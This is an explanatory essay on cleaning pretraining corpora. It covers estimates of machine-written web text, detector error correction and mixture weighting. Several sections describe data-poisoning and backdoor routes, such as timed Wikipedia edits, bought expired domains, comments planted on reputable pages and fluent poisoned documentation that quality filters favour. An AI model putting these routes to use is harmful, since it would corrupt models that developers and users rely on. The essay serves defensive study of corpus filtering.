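# Filtering machine-generated and adversarial text out of pretraining corpora

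## What filtering has to keep out, and how to tell whether it worked

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first trains on, before its developers tune it to follow instructions. The model trains by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, over trillions of tokens. It learns grammar, facts and programming idioms this way, and also errors and slogans if the text contains them often enough. Some of the text comes from books, Wikipedia and research papers, but the largest source is the web (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*).

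A crawler is a program that collects web pages by following links and storing what it finds. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of dated snapshots, also called crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 of these snapshots.

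Common Crawl deliberately leaves its pages uncleaned, so cleaning falls to whoever builds the corpus. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) reports that Common Crawl keeps hate speech, for instance, because researchers who study hate speech need it. The archive is also not a representative sample of the web. The crawler favours domains that many others link to, English dominates, and sites such as Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

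### From crawl to corpus

Builders clean a crawl with a curation pipeline, a series of steps whose order varies little between projects. Software first extracts the main text from each page's HTML. Simple rules then discard pages based on web address, language and surface features of the text. Deduplication removes copies. Many recent pipelines also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the builders consider good, to help decide which pages to keep.

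*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much web text the Allen Institute for AI removed when building its fully open Olmo 3 model family. The process started with 104 crawls from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based steps cut these to 38.7 billion, about 15% of the total. Limits on document length alone removed 40% of the pool, checks for too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and a check for repetition within a page removed 12.5%. The blocklist of web addresses removed less than 1%. Deduplication then reduced the total to 9.7 billion documents, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of those, a little over 1% of the starting number.

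The rule-based pass cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or roughly four and a half cents per million documents. That price largely limits such rules to inexpensive checks like counting characters, because checking whether a claim is true costs more. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe for web pages tests who wrote a page or whether its contents are true.

### Four kinds of unwanted text

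The oldest problem is spam and debris, such as menu text, advertisements, gibberish, and lists of keywords written for search engines. Penedo and colleagues call this "unnatural" language and suggest that it harms models because hardly anyone uses a model to produce such text. Simple rules can detect it from surface features of the text.

Ordinary pages that a language model wrote or revised are a more recent problem. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the crawlable pages they studied contained such text in August 2026. He and Govindan (2026) found in *DeGenTWeb* that 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl's archives from January to July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose. Many of these pages belong to small businesses and local organisations, whose owners presumably weren't thinking about training data. A corpus builder may still want fewer of them, because models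 can get worse over generations of training on earlier models' output, an effect called model collapse.

Some site owners waste crawlers' time with tarpits, which answer unwelcome crawlers with an endless maze of linked pages of generated filler. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a crawler against their own copy of one tarpit, Iocaine, and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when 5,053 addresses were still in its queue. On an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links, the crawler ran out of addresses after 395 requests. Another tarpit, Nepenthes, fills its pages using a Markov generator, an old technique that picks each word according to which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample text, so its output resembles prose but has no coherent meaning.

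Filtering also has to keep out adversarial text, which people publish so that a model trained on it will learn something they want, or will get worse. Poison Fountain, a service that anti-AI activists promote, feeds crawlers fluent documentation and plausible code that contain deliberate mistakes. Three annotators on Zhang's team read 322 of its documents and found at least one defect in 68% of them. One fluent sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. States also have an interest in what models learn. DFRLab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers. Common Crawl had archived 37 of the network's English-language articles by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These counts don't show whether any of the articles reached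 a given model, because developers filter the crawl before they train on it.

### Low quality, machine-written, harmful

A page can be low-quality, machine-written or harmful without being the other two, so a single filter for "junk" can't be expected to remove all three kinds of page.

AI Labyrinth, a tool from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows suspected scrapers a web of decoy pages written by an open-source language model. The company kept the pages factual to avoid spreading misinformation, according to its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), so a model trained on them would learn nothing false. The Pravda network uses AI tools to publish in bulk, but it mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda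 via chatbots*. People presumably wrote much of that material originally, in competent journalistic prose. A perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore remove the harmless decoys and leave any human-written propaganda in place.

Quality filters can also favour poisoned text over real pages. Zhang and colleagues applied the quality classifier from DCLM-baseline, another public corpus, to Poison Fountain's text and to real English pages from the raw crawl. It scored 42.6% of the poisoned text above its threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of the real pages. This is because most of the poisoned text is written as technical documentation, which is much tidier than most of the real web. Olmo 3's classifier may even favour machine-written text in general, because Ettinger and colleagues included chatbot-written material among the examples of good text they trained it on.

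The clearest example is code. The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of defective documents among the poisoned code that annotators read, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

The properties overlap in practice. Much adversarial text is machine-written and some of it is badly formatted, so a filter for one fault will catch some text with another. This is useful, but builders shouldn't rely on it because it depends on how the adversarial text's author happens to write.

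### Why the text carries no label

A watermark is meant to make machine-written text identifiable. As the model generates text, its operator's software slightly shifts the odds among possible next tokens, and someone who knows the pattern can later test a passage for it. Text is unwatermarked if it has no such pattern that the corpus builder can check. This includes all ordinary human writing and a great deal of machine output, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the page.

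Watermarking works best where the operator keeps the model on its own servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the software that picks the tokens, and leave out the watermarking step. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) and *MarkTune* (2025) address this by building the watermark into the parameters. Bakshi and colleagues change only the model's final layer, and report that their mark resists paraphrasing and further training better than earlier ones for open models. This helps with models whose developers choose to mark them, but not with unmarked models that people have already downloaded or with pages already in the crawls.

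Regulation has a similar limit. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to label some AI-generated content, which apply from August 2026, and a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that its watermarking provision applies only to free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which exempts most text the length of a web comment. An author who wants to mislead a model also has good reason to avoid watermarks. It is safer to assume that text from open-weight models and uncooperative authors has no watermark, and to judge it by other means.

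### Measuring a filter

Those other methods make mistakes, and a builder needs to know how many and what kind. The usual test of a filter does not measure this. Penedo and colleagues trained small models, identical except for their data, on about 28 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and kept the filters that raised average scores on eight benchmarks. This is a sensible way to find out whether a filter makes a corpus more useful, but it would probably not detect a few hundred false pages about one company.

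For that, one has to count errors on pages whose origin is known. Suppose a builder has 1,000 pages, of which 200 are machine-written, and runs an AI-text detector over them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of machine-written pages, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags, 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are machine-written, 150 of 190, or 79%.

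A detector's precision depends on its sensitivity and false-positive rate for a given type of text, and also on the share of pages that are machine-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages were machine-written, the same detector would flag 15 of them and 49 of the 980 human ones, and its precision would fall to 23%. Deleting every flagged page would then remove about three human pages for each machine-written one. The share of pages flagged is also a poor estimate of the share that are machine-written. In this second collection, it would be 6.4%, when the true share is 2%.

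Survival rate is the share of a given kind of document that remains after a filter, or after the whole pipeline. If the builder in the first example deletes everything flagged, the survival rate is 25% for machine-written pages and 95% for human pages. The survival rate over several steps is the product of the rates at each step. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text on web pages and followed the pages through filters like those of Olmo 3. The general rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language rules 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was then left, so 5.5% survived all three.

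About 1 in 20 of the planted pages survived, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters were discarding most pages of this type, whatever the comments contained. The low survival rate therefore doesn't show that they recognised the planted text, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who can publish many pages, since few need to get through. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

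A survival rate therefore means little until it is compared with the rate for clean text of the same kind, and the choice of clean text can change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text survived the DCLM-baseline pipeline, but the pipeline also removed all but 0.2% of real technical documentation. Under the rules of C4, an older public corpus, 50.8% of the poisoned text survived, compared with 15.3% of the raw crawl. Most of that gap arises because C4 keeps only English pages, and only 28.1% of the raw crawl was in English. Real technical documentation is a better comparison because it matches the poisoned text in language and genre, and 55.3% of it survived C4.

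## Estimating how much machine-written text a crawl holds

A builder can estimate how much of a crawl is machine-written by running a detector over a sample, but the share it flags can be far from the true share, as in the previous section's example. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the same problem arises in medicine, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill. The paper also gives a correction.

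The correction follows from the definitions. Every flagged page is either machine-written and caught, or human and wrongly flagged, so:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of machine-written ones. The share of machine-written pages is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 12.7%. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If the detector caught only 50% of machine-written pages, the share would be 18.4%. If it instead wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written pages, the share would be 8.1%.

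The false-positive rate is the easier of the two to measure, because people wrote nearly all the text that predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran detectors over research papers from 2020 to 2022 and treated the share flagged as the false-positive rate for later papers. They assumed the detectors missed no machine-written papers, so their estimates are too low if the detectors missed some.

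### A sample of five million pages

Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough estimate for a whole crawl in October 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, using all 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026.

A simple random sample would contain very few pages from the web's best-connected sites, so the researchers sorted the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how well-linked those domains are. They divided the ranking into six tiers and aimed to draw 20,000 domains per snapshot. They took every domain in the top tier, about 900 in all, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. They drew domains at random from the other tiers, and then drew pages at random within each domain. To describe the whole crawl, they weighted each group of pages by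 its actual size.

The estimates cover only pages from which software could extract at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words. This excludes login pages, menus and most short posts. About 58% of Common Crawl's captures met the requirement. Pages that a person wrote and a model then revised count as machine-written.

The statistical model extends the correction formula. It treats each page's true status as unobserved and assumes that detectors measure it with error. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 supply the false-positive rate, since almost every flag in them must be a mistake. The model estimates this rate separately for different languages, page lengths, PageRank tiers and domain endings. Visokay and colleagues had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in the old snapshots.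 Sensitivity had to come from test collections, because no one has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written.

For August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimate these shares of eligible pages:

| Group of pages | Share with machine-written text |
|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
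| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards at these rates gives a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. A corpus built from older snapshots therefore starts with much less machine-written text. Olmo 3's crawls, for instance, end in 2024, and most predate ChatGPT.

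The differences between groups mostly remain when Visokay and colleagues compare pages of similar language, length and centrality. In this comparison, the estimate for .com falls to 26.4%, while .gov and .edu rise to 7.5% and 7.0%. The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, which is not much more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

### How firm the estimate is

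The 95% interval for the overall share is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it depends on the main model's assumption that detectors' error rates changed once, after the last of the old snapshots, and then stayed the same. Researchers can't assume that any snapshot after 2022 is free of machine-written text, so if a detector starts flagging more pages, either machine writing has increased or the detector has become worse at recognising human text. Other versions of the model that keep the assumption about error rates give similar results, from 22.3% to 24.2%.

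Visokay and colleagues also let the false-positive rate change gradually in a test on a small part of the data. The final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed, and the data could not show which amount was right. A change large enough to produce the 9% figure seems unlikely, because human web writing would have had to come to look much more like a model's in under four years. Still, the rise since 2022 is much better established than the exact share of machine-written text.

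The estimate for pages without English is less certain than the one for English pages, and ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across comparable versions of the model. Only one detector, Open Pangram, scored these pages. The estimate of its sensitivity comes from tests on the output of 2023-era models, and more than half of the pages are in languages absent from the test sets. A second detector also scored the English pages but added little information, so the English estimates also depend mainly on Open Pangram.

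### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Two months earlier, the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower figure. The researchers ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and it flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. The later study used the same detector and archive, on pages dated only a month apart, yet its estimate for English-only pages is more than three times as high.

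Much of the gap probably comes from which pages each team counted. The methodology Pew Research Center published with the essay gives no minimum length, so the sample presumably includes many pages with hardly any text. If 58% of English captures have enough text to be eligible, and the rest contain no machine-written text, 32.8% of eligible pages is about 19% of all English pages. Pew's sample may also include pages that mix English with another language. Counting those as English would lower the figure to about 16%.

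Pew also reported the share flagged, without correcting for errors. In the earlier worked example, correction raised the estimate from 10% to 12.7%, which suggests that it would narrow the gap by a few points. The example's inputs only roughly fit Pew's study, though. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, as the example assumes, but the 72% sensitivity comes from a test by Visokay and colleagues at a different threshold.

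The threshold may explain some of the remaining difference. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Pew counted texts scoring 0.2 or more as machine-generated. It chose this cutoff to make its results resemble those of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose a cutoff that gave 1% false positives on human test texts. The detector flagged 4.5% of their old English-only pages, compared with about 1% of Pew's old pages, so their version flags pages more readily.

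Text extraction could also explain part of that difference. Pew used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which can include menus, footers and cookie notices. Visokay and colleagues used software that tries to keep only the main text. A machine-written article may get a lower score when ordinary site text surrounds it.

No one has run both methods on the same pages, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if they counted short pages and skipped text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's result of 10%, but 10% is below the range, so some of the gap remains unexplained. The threshold is a likely cause.

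Both teams do rank domain endings in the same order. In the first half of 2026, Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of the .com pages in Pew's sample, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The ranking is probably more reliable than either team's percentages.

Pew's figures for .gov also show why different kinds of pages need different false-positive rates. The detector flagged 0.76% of .gov pages in early 2026, so correcting with a 1% false-positive rate would give a negative prevalence. Before ChatGPT, it flagged only about 0.3% of .gov pages, and using that as the false-positive rate gives a prevalence of about 0.6%. But this estimate depends on about five flagged pages out of 669. Visokay and colleagues designed their sampling to avoid such small groups.

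### New pages and old pages

Many pages in a crawl are older than ChatGPT, so studies that look only at new pages find higher shares of machine-written text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive covering August 2022 to May 2025. They took the earliest archived copy of each address and no more than one address per host. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, leaving out pages where that paragraph was under 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

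The 35% figure is an uncorrected share of sites, not pages. Taking one address per host gives a hair salon's site the same weight as a national newspaper's. Visokay and colleagues found the most machine-written text on small, poorly connected sites, so the machine-written share of new pages may have been lower than 35%.

Pew Research Center also found 35%, among pages in its July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew describes the two results as broadly in line, but the match is probably partly a coincidence. Only 10% to 15% of Pew's pages had a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset of the web. Pew's figure also pools pages from more than three and a half years, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers sites that were new in mid-2025.

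A narrower definition can raise the share further. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new English-language articles have been mainly machine-written since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing firm, included only articles and list-style posts with a publication date and a particular kind of markup. Site owners often add this markup to help search engines, so the sample may contain an unusual amount of text written to attract search traffic. Sorting articles into two groups also hides mixed writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are no longer purely human or AI work.

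Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed level for over a year, while the share in the whole crawl has kept rising. If half of new articles are machine-written but only a quarter of all pages are, the overall share will keep rising as new pages replace old ones, even if the share of new articles does not. This doesn't explain why the rise has sped up. Machine writing may be spreading to product listings, company pages and other text that Graphite doesn't count, though neither study tests this.

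The four studies are not fully independent, because all of them use detectors from Pangram. Three rely on these detectors mainly or entirely, and Graphite averages Pangram's results with those of two other companies. If Pangram's detectors consistently miss some kind of machine-written text, all four estimates could be too low.

### What a builder can use

The overall figure of about 24% is a share of pages, but a language model trains on tokens. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words contain machine-written text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. If so, pages with machine-written text hold more than 24% of the crawl's words, although people may have written many of those words. Part of the difference between long and short pages could be an error, because they assume that detectors are equally sensitive at every length, and detectors tend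 to be weaker on short texts.

The more important limitation is that the share varies so much with date, language and source. The invented detector from the previous section has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 23.6% of pages are machine-written, about 82% of its flags will be correct. On .com pages, where the share is 29.5%, this rises to 86%. On .edu pages it falls to about 49%, so deleting every flagged page there would remove roughly one human page for each machine-written one. In a snapshot from early 2023, even fewer flags would be correct, because prevalence is about as low as in the previous section's second collection. A builder should therefore estimate prevalence separately for each main group of pages before deciding how to filter it.

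## Choosing and weighting sources

The share of machine-written text varies widely between sites and periods, so a corpus builder can avoid some of it using only a page's address, date or origin, before any software analyzes the text. This takes little compute, but it treats every page from a source alike.

### Blocklists and trusted sites

A URL blocklist removes pages based on their web addresses. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words, using lists from the web corpora FineWeb and RefinedWeb. This removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. The lists target spam and adult content, and it is rarely possible to tell from a web address whether a model wrote the page or whether its claims are true.

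A builder could add the addresses of known propaganda sites to a blocklist, but there are too many sites for anyone to check them all. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones, in a 200-billion-token sample of cleaned Common Crawl text.

The opposite approach is to keep only sites that other people seem to trust. Penedo and colleagues describe how WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, took only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. A builder today could favour well-linked sites instead. This would help because Visokay and colleagues found less machine-written text on those sites, but a strict preference for them would discard most of the crawl, including much human writing.

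### Using only old snapshots

A snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very little text from language models, so a builder who uses only such snapshots needs no detector. This cut-off excludes nearly all machine-written text (a sensitivity of nearly 100%), but it also excludes every newer page written by people (a false-positive rate of 100%). If 23.6% of eligible pages in the August 2026 snapshot contain machine-written text, leaving that snapshot out discards about three pages without such text for every page with it. The real loss is smaller, because older snapshots already hold some of the same pages.

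The greater drawback is the loss of current knowledge. A model pretrained this way in December 2026 would learn nothing about the previous four years of events, laws, research and software. Its developers could add newer text in later training, or let the model search the web, but they would then have to filter that text too. A cut-off also doesn't remove older spam or propaganda that people wrote themselves.

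Ettinger and colleagues did not use such a cut-off. Their web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024. Their Wikipedia text ends in March 2023 and their arXiv papers in April 2023, but that is because the team reused older datasets. A reasonable compromise would be to take most web text from old snapshots and add recent pages from domains with little machine-written text, such as .gov and .edu. This would cover new laws and research better than new products or sport.

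### Curated and openly licensed text

A builder can also assemble a corpus from chosen collections. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. Its 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, old books, parliamentary debates, code and discussion forums. They left out datasets generated by language models because it is unclear who can license such text.

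Checking licences took manual work. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply only to a single image on the page, so they inspected the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those that licensed all their content openly. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They excluded some sources, including one collection of YouTube transcripts, because they could not be sure that the licence information came from the copyright holder.

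This check on rights doesn't establish who or what wrote the text. The team collected the corpus in late 2024, and its forum posts, code and wiki pages may include machine-written text that people posted under an open licence. Much of the rest is safer because of its age. American books from before 1929, for instance, can't contain machine-written text.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of this text. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. This shows that curated text can be enough to train a useful small model, but it is weaker evidence about large ones, because the collection is about a fifth the size of Olmo 3's deduplicated web text.

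### How DoReMi sets weights

Most builders therefore combine curated sources with web text and must decide how much of each to use. They express the decision as domain weights, the shares of training drawn from each source or category. (A "domain" in this sense is a group of documents, which may come from many websites.)

Builders used to set these weights by intuition or by training many models on different mixtures. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that takes less compute and uses two small models of 280 million parameters each. A reference model trains on the default weights, and a proxy model trains while an algorithm adjusts the weights.

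The method compares the two models' losses. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so lower is better. The excess loss for a domain is the proxy's average loss minus the reference model's. The training objective is:

minimise over the proxy's parameters, and maximise over the weights, the sum over domains of (weight × excess loss)

The maximising part shifts weight towards the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind the reference model, and the minimising part trains the proxy to catch up. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

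1. It computes each domain's excess loss, counting any token on which the proxy does better as zero.
2. It multiplies each domain's weight by *e* raised to the power of that excess loss.
3. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then blends in 0.1% of an equal split so that no weight reaches zero.

If two domains each start with a weight of 50% and have excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1, their new weights are about 52.5% and 47.5%. The final weights are the averages over all steps, and the full-size model trains on a corpus sampled to match them.

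This method gives little weight to gibberish, which neither model can predict, and to very easy text, which both models predict well, because the excess loss is small in both cases. It should therefore give little weight to a domain of random filler, such as the pages from a crawler tarpit. It probably wouldn't reduce the weight of fluent false text, which a model can learn to predict as readily as true text.

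Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, an older corpus with 22 domains. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five question-answering and text-completion tasks. Finding the weights took 8% of the compute used to train that model. The weight on filtered Common Crawl text rose from 11% to 61%, while Wikipedia's fell from 9.2% to 7.0% and that of PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The method therefore improved the model by training it less on edited sources and more on the open web. Using a larger proxy model shifted weight to a different web collection, so the weights also depend on the proxy.

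### Tuning the mixture to benchmarks

More recent methods train many small models on fixed mixtures and use the results to predict which mixture will work best. Wettig and colleagues applied this approach to the web with a system called WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. The team used a large language model to label example pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to label the whole corpus.

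They trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a different mixture, for topics and formats separately. They then fitted a statistical model to predict, from the mixture, the loss on MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. They searched for the topic mixture and the format mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and combined the two by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share.

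Tuning the mixture to MMLU added much more science and technology text, while tuning it to HellaSwag added more home and hobby pages and many more tutorials. A mixture tuned to both raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture factual errors, so a false tutorial counts the same as a correct one.

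Their work also shows that quality classifiers change the mixture of topics and formats without anyone setting weights. The team copied the topic and format shares that the FineWeb-Edu classifier produced, but chose pages at random within each category. This kept 84% of the classifier's average gain. The same method kept only 35% of the DCLM classifier's average gain, so more of that gain comes from which pages the classifier picks within a category.

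Olmo 3's mixture comes from a similar method, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix*. The Olmo team trained a "swarm" of 30-million-parameter models on random mixtures, using about five times as many models as domains. For each benchmark task, they fitted a separate model to predict the score from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. They also limited the repetition of any domain to roughly four to seven times, because too much repetition makes a model worse.

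The team set the weights in stages because the sources kept changing during the work. They first balanced the web topics and the main sources, then programming languages, then the topics of the PDFs. At each later stage, they froze the earlier mixture and treated it as one domain, which reduced the number of small models they had to train. Within each web topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A poisoned document that scores well could therefore appear several times in training, and the share of documents that survive filtering would not reflect this repetition.

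*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out that all these methods assume a mixture that works well for a small model will also work well for a large one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, then comparing how the mixtures ranked at each size. The correlation with the 1-billion-parameter rankings was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million.

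Both that test and the choice of weights concern benchmark performance. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering, none of which measures resistance to manipulation. A mixture could make a model easier to mislead about a company or a war without changing its score. Olmo 3's mixture greatly increases the weight of science and software pages, the categories where Poison Fountain's false documentation would probably fall.

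Builders could make resistance to planted text one of the tasks by planting test documents in the swarm's training data. None of the mixing methods described here does this. Fairly small models might be enough, since Graf and colleagues measured the effects of planted text in models with as few as 65 million parameters.

### What doubling a trusted source does

Weights must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. Doubling a trusted source's weight from *w* to 2*w* multiplies every other source's weight by (1 − 2*w*) / (1 − *w*), provided the others keep their proportions. The table applies this to Olmo 3's final mixture, treating the academic PDFs and Wikipedia as trusted and Common Crawl as untrusted.

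| Source | Actual share | If PDFs double | If Wikipedia doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 76.1% | 64.1% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 27.2% | 13.6% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Code, mathematics and arXiv | 10.3% | 8.7% | 10.3% |

Doubling the PDFs cuts the web's share by about 16%. Doubling Wikipedia cuts it by only 0.03 percentage points, because Wikipedia is so small.

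Even the larger change gives little protection against an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents. In earlier experiments that Graf and colleagues cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If the original mixture held 300 poisoned web pages and the builder removed web pages at random to make room for the PDFs, about 253 would remain. Reweighting is more useful against machine-written text in general, where the share probably matters more than the count.

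### Trusted sources can change

Favouring a trusted source also assumes that its text is still as reliable as when the source earned that trust. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways this assumption can fail.

The first involves datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content, so people who download the dataset later get whatever those addresses then hold. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and replace the content. The team examined ten image datasets, most of them with captions, and estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. They looked for signs of a real attack on two of the datasets and found none.

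Six datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file, so that downloaders can discard any file whose hash no longer matches. This stops the attack but loses a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues checked one dataset from 2018 and found that 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the changes were presumably harmless, such as resizing.

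Common Crawl stores the pages it collects, so someone who later buys a site can't alter old snapshots. The buyer can still put new text on the site for future snapshots, and other sites may still link to it. A corpus builder who favours well-linked sites or keeps a fixed list of trusted ones could then give that text extra weight.

The second weakness is that corpus builders use periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but a copy made before the correction keeps the bad edit permanently. The copies were made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that well-timed changes could have reached 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attack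 well below these rates.

The researchers proposed two remedies. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit that lasts the average review time of 2.5 hours. Holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with about 50% with a five-minute window. They told Wikipedia about both remedies but do not report that it adopted either.

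This risk still matters for Olmo 3, even though Wikipedia has a small weight in its training data. The final mixture includes 4.24 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.006% of them. Ettinger and colleagues describe cleaning steps that remove markup and very short pages from these sources, but these steps would not catch a well-written false edit.

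### Checking where text came from

The open web is harder to protect because it has no editors to correct a snapshot and no agreed original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many sites. This would make attacks harder but would also favour groups like the Pravda network, which republish the same material in bulk.

Graf and colleagues, who studied comments planted on otherwise reputable pages, propose three checks:

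- Extraction software could separate readers' comments from the main text, then remove them or filter them more strictly.
- Builders could flag or reduce the weight of pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Builders could compare snapshots of the same page over time and flag those with new comments.

The first check looks the most practical. Graf and colleagues detected comments on only 3.4% of the pages they sampled, so removing comments would lose relatively little text. Removing all user-submitted text would lose much more, because it would include question-and-answer forums, one of the formats that Wettig and colleagues' MMLU mixture favours most. Comparing snapshots would flag many legitimate pages, since active sites constantly gain comments, and it wouldn't work for sites without an earlier snapshot.

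No builder has publicly reported using any of the three. Graf and colleagues write that current pipelines work mainly on whole documents and don't distinguish user comments from a page's main content. Commercial developers publish little about their pipelines, so some may do more. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps only the most recent copy of near-duplicates, so its steps would need reordering before it could compare snapshots.

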